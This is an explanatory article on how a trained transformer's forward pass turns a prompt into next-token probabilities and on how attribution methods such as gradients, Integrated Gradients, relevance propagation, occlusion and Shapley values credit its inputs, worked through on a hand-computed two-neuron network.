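# Inference in trained deep networks: how a forward pass turns inputs into outputs, and how its results are explained

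## What a trained network computes when it is queried

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants. Most of these are weights, which multiply the network's inputs. A network is deep if it applies many layers of these multiplications in sequence. Inference means running a trained network on an input while keeping its weights fixed. For example, the network may turn a photograph into a score for each possible label, or a stretch of text into a score for each possible next word. The arithmetic that leads from input to output is called the forward pass.

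To explain why a network labelled a photograph "wolf", or why it continued a sentence with a particular word, researchers mostly examine that arithmetic. They attribute the output to particular pixels or words in the input, or to parts of the network's interior. Following their work requires some knowledge of the arithmetic and of what it means to attribute a number to one part of a computation.

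### Training changes the weights, inference does not

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The models behind today's chat assistants are neural networks that do this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network's size is its number of parameters, which include the weights it multiplies by and the biases it adds. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

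Training finds values for all those numbers. At each position in the training text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the actual next token. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.11. The program then works backwards through the network to calculate whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, a procedure called gradient descent. Developers of chat models adjust the weights this way first on raw text, then on examples of instructions with good responses, and then in a further stage that favours the responses people preferred.

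Training therefore contains forward passes too, a huge number of them. At inference nobody computes a loss afterwards and nobody adjusts a weight.

Prompting can change a language model's behaviour a good deal, but it doesn't change the weights. A few worked examples in the prompt can raise a model's accuracy on a task it handled badly without them, which researchers call "in-context learning". Jurafsky and Martin point out that only the context and the activations differ. An activation is an intermediate number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes for a given input. Because the weights stay the same, the next user queries the same function.

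### One layer

The basic building block takes a vector of inputs x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

h = φ(Wx + b)

Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights 0.5 and −2, and bias 1. For the inputs 3 and 1, its weighted sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so its activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

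Without φ, a hundred linear layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. The nonlinearity of φ also makes the network's results hard to explain. In a purely linear function, each input contributes its weight times its value, so credit is easy to assign. In the neuron above, the credit the first input deserves depends on the second. Raising the first input from 3 to 4 lifts the activation from 0.5 to 1 if the second input is 1, but has no effect if the second input is 2.

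### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that combines layers of the kind just described with a mechanism for moving information between words. Jurafsky and Martin's running example, the prompt "So long and thanks for", illustrates a complete forward pass.

The text first becomes tokens. Here there are five, one per word, but words and tokens often don't match one to one. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a browser tool that runs OpenAI's small language model GPT-2 and displays its intermediate results, gives the example "Data visualization empowers", where the last word splits into "em" and "powers". Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's 1905 papers.

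Each token has a number, which picks out a row of a table learned in training. The row is the token's embedding, a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-2 adds to this embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the network the same set of vectors. The network now has five vectors, one for each position.

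From here on, every layer adds to these vectors and never replaces them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running vector at each position the name "residual stream": at any depth it is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole update in one line:

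stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

In most current designs, both parts take a normalised copy of the stream as input. Normalising subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. A model may have from a dozen to about a hundred layers.

Attention is the only step in which one position can draw on another. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. Each head has its own learned matrices, and with them it computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. Consider the last position, "for". The head takes the dot product of the query at "for" with the key at each position up to and including "for" itself, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length to keep the scores moderate. In the original transformer that length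 was 64, so it divided by 8. The softmax function, which comes up again at the end of the pass, turns the five scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds up the five value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds the outcome to the stream at "for":

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weights αᵢⱼ = softmax of the scores over all j ≤ i

output at i = W_O (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ)

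A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what information it carries over. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable and that the heads in a layer act independently, each adding its own vector to the residual stream. Because of this independence, one can meaningfully ask what a single head did.

The condition j ≤ i means that no position draws on a later one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". A reader who finishes the sentence knows that "it" refers to the chicken. But "tired" cannot influence the vector that the transformer computes at "it". Given only the words up to that point, the sentence could still end in "wide", so a useful attention head gives high weight to both "chicken" and "road".

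After attention comes the MLP. It works on each position separately, with the same weights at every position, and is a pair of the simple layers described above with the bend only in the middle:

MLP(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The original transformer had 512 entries in the stream and 2,048 neurons in each MLP, and that one-to-four ratio is still typical. Each neuron computes one weighted sum of the stream's entries. If the neuron is active, it multiplies its fixed column of W₂ by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

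Layers only add to the stream, which makes their contributions easy to tell apart but does not guarantee that they survive to the end. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads remove information by reading it and writing back its negative, which clears the space for something else.

After the last layer adds its output to the vector at the final position, the network normalises the vector again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Applying the same matrix to the vector at an earlier layer shows which tokens would score highest at that point. In an example from Northeastern University, the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" yields "thing" at an early layer, then "jazz", then "horn" twice, and finally "trumpet".

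Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, each logit is very nearly a sum too, with one term for the embedding and one for each head and each MLP. The only obstacle to an exact sum is the final normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on the whole stream. Fixing that number at its value in the run makes the split exact. The embedding's term can express little more than which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack"; everything that depends on wider context has to come from the layers. Each term counts only what a part contributed directly. A head in the third layer also changes what all the later layers read, but that effect is counted in their terms.

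### From logits to text

Logits can be any real numbers. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always e times, or about 2.7 times, as probable.

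Jurafsky and Martin use a simplified four-word vocabulary for the word that follows "So long and thanks for". The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The forward pass ends here, and a separate rule picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, "all" in this case. It gives the same text every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs, but the text tends to be bland and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. With pure sampling, each of the many thousands of unlikely tokens has a tiny chance of being drawn, but together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent.

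Practical systems therefore adjust the distribution before drawing a token. Many divide the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 10 it falls to 0.27, close to an even split among the four words. Others restrict the draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k), or to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p (top-p). With p at 0.4, "all" exceeds the threshold by itself, so it is always chosen.

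The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. In the textbook's example, after "all" is appended, the most probable next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. A hundred-token answer therefore takes a hundred forward passes, and the input to each pass includes all the tokens generated before it.

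If the loop reprocessed the whole text for each new token, it would repeat most of its work. No position draws on later ones, so adding a token to the end leaves the vectors at earlier positions unchanged in every layer. The new position uses only the keys and values from those earlier positions. Programs therefore store them in memory, in a key-value cache, and process only the newest token. For a prompt of five tokens and an answer of a hundred, a program without the cache would process 5 + 6 + … + 104 = 5,450 positions. With the cache, it processes 104. The work per token still grows with the length of the text, because the network compares each new query with every stored key.

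Because the loop runs a separate forward pass for each token, an explanation of one pass accounts for one set of next-token probabilities, not for a whole paragraph. If the program drew "the" when "all" was more probable, the pass explains why "the" had a probability of 0.33, but a random number determined that it was drawn.

### What it means to attribute an output

An attribution is a score that measures how much one part of a computation accounts for a chosen output. Anyone who computes one must choose which output to explain, which units to score, and what to compare the actual run with. Published explanations often leave one of these choices unstated, and two attributions based on different choices can conflict without either being wrong.

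An explanation of the output could account for the logit of "all", its probability, or the gap of 0.3 between its logit and that of "the". If a head adds 5 to every logit in the vocabulary, it accounts for much of the logit of "all" but none of its probability, since softmax depends only on differences between logits. Explaining the gap answers the narrower question of why "all" scored higher than "the", and leaves out whatever raised both logits equally.

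The units may be the five tokens of the prompt, the pixels of an image, single neurons, attention heads, or whole layers. Coarse units hide differences among their parts. If the units are very fine, each one may seem to matter little because others do the same job.

The choice of comparison, or baseline, gets the least attention and can decide the result. Suppose a head adds 0.8 to the logit of "all" on this prompt and 0.7 on an average prompt. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the logit by 0.8, but replacing it with its average output lowers the logit by only 0.1. The head looks much more important with the zero baseline because the drop includes the 0.7 that the head adds on an average prompt. The same problem arises for inputs. One early method for images covers patches with grey squares and records the change in the prediction, so its scores measure the effect of replacing each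 patch with grey.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups attribution methods by what they score. Input attribution, which the paper and much of the literature call feature attribution, scores pixels, tokens or other inputs. Component attribution scores parts of the network, and training-data attribution scores training examples. Separate research communities developed the three kinds of method and use different terms, but Zhang and colleagues argue that all three rely on the same few techniques: changing something and measuring the effect, using gradients to estimate that effect, or fitting a simple linear model to the effects of many such changes.

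| Kind of attribution | What receives credit | The most direct test | The weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels, tokens | Blank out one input and rerun the pass | Stay fixed |
| Component | Neurons, heads, layers | Replace one activation and rerun the pass | Stay fixed |
| Training data | Training examples | Leave out one example and train again | Differ in each retrained model |

The same techniques take far more computation when applied to training examples than to input pixels. Testing every pixel of a 224-by-224 image takes about 50,000 forward passes, which is slow but feasible, and gradient methods need only one or a few forward and backward passes. Testing every training example directly takes one complete training run per example, which is infeasible for a large language model, so researchers approximate. Influence functions, a tool from classical statistics, use first and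 second derivatives of the loss to estimate how the trained weights would have changed without a given example. Their theory assumes a much simpler loss surface than that of a deep network, though researchers have applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. TracIn instead follows the training run and measures at each step how closely the gradient for a training example aligns with the gradient for the query.

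Leaving out one example at a time also has a flaw that more computing power would not fix. If a fact appears twice in the training data, removing either copy changes the model's output very little, so both copies get a score near zero even though the model learned the fact from them.

### What the pass contains and what it leaves out

Attribution to inputs and attribution to components both work on the forward pass because, once the weights are fixed, the output depends only on the input. A researcher with access to the network can record every multiplication, addition and nonlinear function that leads to a particular set of logits. The researcher can also rerun the pass, exchange one token or overwrite one activation, and see how the logits change. The backward computation that training uses to adjust weights can give the sensitivity of a logit to an input or an activation without changing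 the weights.

A forward pass does not show how the weights came to have their values. Jurafsky and Martin mention that a model trained on enough sentences in which "The professor said that" continues with "he" may come to associate professors with men. Input attribution applied to such a model might show that the word "professor" raised the logit of "he", and component attribution might find the heads and neurons through which it did so. Both findings could be correct without showing that the association came from the training text, or from which part of it. Tracing the association to its source requires training-data attribution.

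Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExPLAIND* that explanations limited to a network's components may miss both the examples that shaped a component and how it developed during optimisation. To address this, they propose an exact equation for networks trained with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent. They prove that the final prediction equals the untrained network's prediction minus a sum of contributions, one for every combination of training example, training step and parameter, and minus a further term for weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights that AdamW applies.

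Computing the contributions involves an integral along each training step, which is approximated in practice by a sum over points. With 100 points per step, the identity reproduced every classification decision of three small trained networks. With 10, it agreed with a small transformer trained on modular addition only about 75 percent of the time, so although the theorem is exact, the computation needs enough points to be accurate. Even a modest network with a million parameters and ten outputs, trained for a thousand steps on ten thousand examples, would have a hundred trillion separate scores for a single query. Eichin and colleagues avoid computing and storing all of these by summing over groups before they store anything and by skipping training steps. Their method also does not explain the role of the input's parts.

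So "why this output?" can mean either what in the input and the network produced the output, given these weights, or why the weights are as they are. The forward pass contains the answer to the first question but helps little with the second.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a complete record of a forward pass would be a list of numbers that no one could read, so it would not be an explanation. Every usable explanation selects and summarises, and may do so badly. We therefore need a standard for judging explanations.

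Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that earlier work often conflated. An explanation's faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model", while its plausibility is how convincing people find it. For a forward pass, "reasoning process" can simply mean what the network computed, and faithfulness is then how closely an explanation matches that computation.

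An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation. If developers attach a second network to a classifier and train it on explanations written by people, its output will read well because the training rewarded that, but nothing in the training makes it match what the classifier computes. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst case of all, which seems right because a judge given no explanation would at least know that one was missing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself.

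An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that displays a heat map over the words of its input. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking maps, and they make better decisions than they would without the maps, even though every map misrepresents what the model relied on.

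Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the computation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Zhang and colleagues write that human evaluation can in many cases be "a gold standard" for attributions, though they concede that it scales poorly and may carry biases. The two positions conflict less if one judges readability and usefulness separately from faithfulness. Experts can say whether an attribution is readable or helps them find mislabelled data. Jacovi and Goldberg have the better argument about whether it describes the computation, and because the forward pass is fixed and repeatable, this can be tested without human judgement. If an explanation names certain tokens as important, one can erase them and check whether the output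 changes, then erase the others instead and check whether it stays the same.

Testing an explanation by erasing the top-ranked tokens assumes that the tokens contribute roughly independently of one another, which is false in general, as the example of the neuron with two inputs showed. Jacovi and Goldberg found other assumptions in the literature, including that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. This is doubtful, because two programs can sort every list identically using different procedures. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and they note that researchers had used them mostly to find counterexamples, showing that one method after another was not faithful everywhere.

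They expect that to continue, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will differ from the computation for some inputs. They would rather researchers measure how faithful an explanation is. A method may be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful for one group of similar inputs but not another. A good test result for an explanation therefore holds only for cases like those tested.

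## A network computed by hand: six ways to credit its inputs

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand, because its whole arithmetic fits on three lines:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or (1, 1) for short. The weighted sum in the first neuron is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so h₁ = 2. In the second it is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The output y is therefore 2. The baseline, or reference input, is (0, 0), where y is 0. Running the network with only one input switched on gives two more values:

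| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six common input attribution methods, applied to the pass at (1, 1), give three different pairs of scores. Much of the disagreement comes from how they treat the neuron h₂, which is inactive at (1, 1) but becomes active when x₁ is set to 0, offsetting half of the loss from h₁.

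### Gradient and gradient times input

The gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each input, ∂y/∂xᵢ. Near (1, 1) only h₁ is active, so y = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the gradient is (2, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.1 would raise y by 0.2, and raising x₂ by 0.1 would raise y by 0.1.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input, xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ. Because both inputs are 1, the scores are again (2, 1), but the two methods measure different things. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments, where the final capital is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the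 final capital and the second for $10,000. Gradient times input gives these amounts, so it ranks the first investment higher.

In the two-neuron network, the gradient-times-input scores add up to 3, but the output is 2. The difference is the bias of −1 in h₁, which belongs to neither input.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and hand its value back through the network, one layer at a time. They call the amount that reaches a unit its relevance, and require the total to stay the same from layer to layer. In the basic rule, each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its weighted sum zⱼ:

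Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. The output starts with relevance 2. All of it goes to h₁, since h₂ added nothing. The weighted sum in h₁ was 2 + 1 − 1, so x₁ receives 2, x₂ receives 1, and the bias receives −1.

The scores (2, 1) match gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that this holds for every network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, provided the bias receives its share of the relevance, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same result differently. The methods agree because relevance propagation in effect replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input, and for ReLU both equal 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio becomes very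 large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the method then failed to produce meaningful scores.

The scores depend on how the rule treats the bias. Bach and colleagues introduce their rule on a small network without biases, where the inputs alone make up the denominator. If we leave the bias out of the denominator here, x₁ receives two thirds of the relevance and x₂ one third, so the scores become (4/3, 2/3), which add up to 2.

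### Integrated Gradients

The gradient at one point can fail to reflect how the output changed as the input moved to that point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1. The gradient at 2 is therefore zero, and x gets no credit for a change that it alone caused.

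Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

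In the two-neuron network, the line runs through the points (t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The weighted sum in h₁ is 3t − 1, so h₁ is active only when t is above ⅓. The weighted sum in h₂ is −t, so h₂ is never active. The gradient is (0, 0) for the first third of the line and (2, 1) for the rest, so the average gradient is (4/3, 2/3), and these are also the scores.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

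Occlusion sets one input at a time to its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline)

Both runs are in the table above. Removing either x₁ or x₂ lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the scores are (1, 1).

Occlusion removes each input only from the complete set. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, measure what an input adds to every possible subset S of the others and take a weighted average:

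φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The weighted sum is an input's average contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time. With two inputs, x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and from 1 to 2 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 1. The same calculation gives 1 for x₂.

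Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on these values. They showed that several earlier methods, including relevance propagation, explain a prediction as a sum of one score per input. Among such sums, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model increases that input's contribution or leaves it the same.

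### What the silent neuron changes

Deleting h₂ from the network leaves the output at (1, 1) unchanged at 2. Gradient, gradient times input, relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients also give the same scores as before, because h₂ is inactive at (1, 1) and all along the line from the baseline. The occlusion scores change from (1, 1) to (2, 1), because h₂ no longer compensates when x₁ is removed. The Shapley values change from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5).

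This counts in occlusion's favor if the score is meant to predict what would happen without x₁, because the backup neuron h₂ is part of the trained network and ignoring it would make the prediction wrong. But the score's dependence on a silent neuron looks like a flaw if the score is meant to describe the arithmetic that ran. Similar backups occur in real language models, for instance among the attention heads of GPT-2.

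The rest of the disagreement comes from the threshold in h₁. Even without h₂, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ, because h₁ stays at zero until its inputs together overcome the bias.

Occlusion and Shapley values use only the four runs in the table, whose outputs fit y = x₁ + x₂ exactly, so both methods weight the inputs equally. Near (1, 1), however, the network computes 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, so a small change in x₁ affects the output twice as much as the same change in x₂. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that generalizes this difference. In it, eight well-known methods, including occlusion, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, all approximate the network with a simple model, but they differ in the region where they fit that model and in how they measure its error.

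### Completeness, baselines and cost

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Here that difference is 2.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Passes for n inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 2 | 1 | 3, or 2 with the bias | 1 forward, 1 backward |
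| Integrated Gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | usually 20 to 300 of each |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | n + 1 forward |
| Shapley values, exact | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2ⁿ forward |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete for any network of this kind. Occlusion happens to be complete in this example, but it would not be if the network computed the smaller of its two inputs. Removing either input from (1, 1) would then lower the output by 1, so the occlusion scores would add up to 2, although the output had risen only from 0 to 1.

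A stricter requirement than completeness is that the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in the output when the whole group is removed. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n, for groups of size n. They proved that the methods they compared, which include gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, satisfy it for every group size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same scores. A single score per input cannot show how inputs act together. In their tests, a shallow network that classified the sentiment of film reviews behaved almost linearly, and the methods agreed.

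If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (½, ½), Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give (1, ½). They no longer disagree because h₁ is active and h₂ is silent everywhere between the new baseline and the input, so the network is linear there.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives any black pixel a score of zero because the pixel does not differ from the baseline, even if the network identified the object by that pixel's blackness.

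SHAP replaces the single baseline with an average over data. When an input is missing, Lundberg and Lee take the expected output given the inputs that remain. Suppose the four inputs in the first table are equally common. The average output is then 1, and the SHAP values at (1, 1) are (½, ½), which account for the rise from 1 to 2. Software often assumes that the inputs are independent, which simplifies the calculation. Without that assumption, an input that doesn't affect the output can receive credit merely because it is correlated with one that does.

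Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs, they require 1,048,576 runs of the network. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following even one order of adding the pixels takes 10,000 runs. Lundberg and Lee proposed an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which runs the network on a sample of on-off patterns and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. They chose the weights so that the regression would return the exact Shapley values if it included every pattern.

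### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

Since the methods disagree and nobody has a list of correct scores, Sundararajan and colleagues began from properties that they thought any attribution should have:

- *Sensitivity.* If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature on which the function does not depend at all gets zero.
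- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they are built inside.
- *Linearity.* The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- *Completeness.* The scores add up to the change from the baseline.
- *Symmetry.* Two inputs that play interchangeable roles, with equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

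Any method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input satisfies the first four. The straight line is the only single path that always satisfies the fifth as well.

Sundararajan and colleagues criticise relevance propagation for violating implementation invariance. They build two networks that compute the same function and report that the method scores the inputs differently in each. This seems to contradict the proof that relevance propagation equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, because gradients depend only on the function. The discrepancy depends on whether the denominator includes the bias. In their example, at the input (3, 1), leaving the bias out gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. Including it gives (3, −1) for both. The criticism therefore applies only to the version that leaves out the bias, at least for ReLU networks.

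The axioms do not determine whether to use Integrated Gradients or Shapley values either. Shapley values also add up changes along paths, but they average over several paths, each of which switches on one input at a time, and such averages satisfy all five axioms too. In the two-neuron network, one path goes from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the other goes through (0, 1), where h₂ is active. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each input ½. The researchers concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

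They still prefer the straight line for practical reasons. It needs fewer passes, and it avoids mixtures of input and baseline, such as half a photograph on a black background, that may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

### The impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large group of methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

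The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness is defined as above, except that the baseline may be a distribution of inputs. The scores then add up to f(x) minus the average output over that distribution. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

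Suppose someone uses the score of input j to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when xⱼ varies within a distance δ of its present value, such as that the output rises with xⱼ or that it falls. Any rule for making this decision from the score has a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate. Bilodeau and colleagues take each rate in the worst case over all models that fit the descriptions. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, a total of 1. They prove that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can get a total above 1.

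It needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline puts some weight on values of xⱼ outside the small neighbourhood, and that the model accepts inputs there. A black-image baseline satisfies this for any pixel that is not nearly black. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

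The proof works because completeness ties the score to the baseline, which may be far from the input. If a model has a single input with value 1 and baseline 0, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). The model f(x) = x rises everywhere and gets a score of 1. Another model rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. It also gets a score of 1, even though it is falling near the input. Any local behaviour can be given any score by changing the function outside the neighbourhood of the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because such a model may depend on only one of them.

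The two-neuron network contains an example too. At the input (0.2, 1) the output is 1, and it stays exactly 1 for any x₁ from 0 to 0.5, because h₁ rises by as much as h₂ falls. Integrated Gradients still gives x₁ a score of −2/7, because on most of the line from (0, 0) to the input, h₁ has not yet switched on and a larger x₁ only reduces h₂. The opposite error occurs at (0.5, 1), where the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 although increasing x₁ to 0.6 raises the output from 1 to 1.2.

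Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers made this kind of inference. They concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain rules had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Shapley values near zero do not generally justify that conclusion.

### Tests on trained networks

A worst case over every function a network could represent may have little bearing on the functions that training finds. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection in two ways, first by considering a very simple family of one-input models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign from the slope in between 25 and 50 percent of these models.

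They then trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone, and the other three contained small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attribution scores for 20 test examples. They tested whether the scores predicted if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output responded to the feature unusually strongly. To find the correct answers, they varied the feature by up to 10 percent of its range and ran the network on the altered inputs.

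SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all these tests. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method beat guessing by much on the images. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, and a user could not have predicted this from the data.

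The results on tables seem more informative than those on images, because the image tests covered single pixels, which few users of a heat map care about. The table results also make it hard to argue that the theorem matters only for contrived functions.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the network on the inputs that would answer it. In the two-neuron network, this answers two questions without an attribution. To learn whether a slightly larger x₁ would raise the output, someone can run (1.1, 1) and get 2.2. To learn what happens without x₁, they can run (0, 1) and get 1.

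For a larger network, they analyse a test of whether a feature matters at all. It tries n random values of the feature within a range δ and reports an effect if the output ever moves by more than ε. The test never reports an effect that is absent. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the test finds a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a probability of 92 percent. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of effects of this size. That many runs is practical for a small model, but a whole image, or every token in a long prompt, would require too many unless the user can narrow the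 question or assume more about the model.

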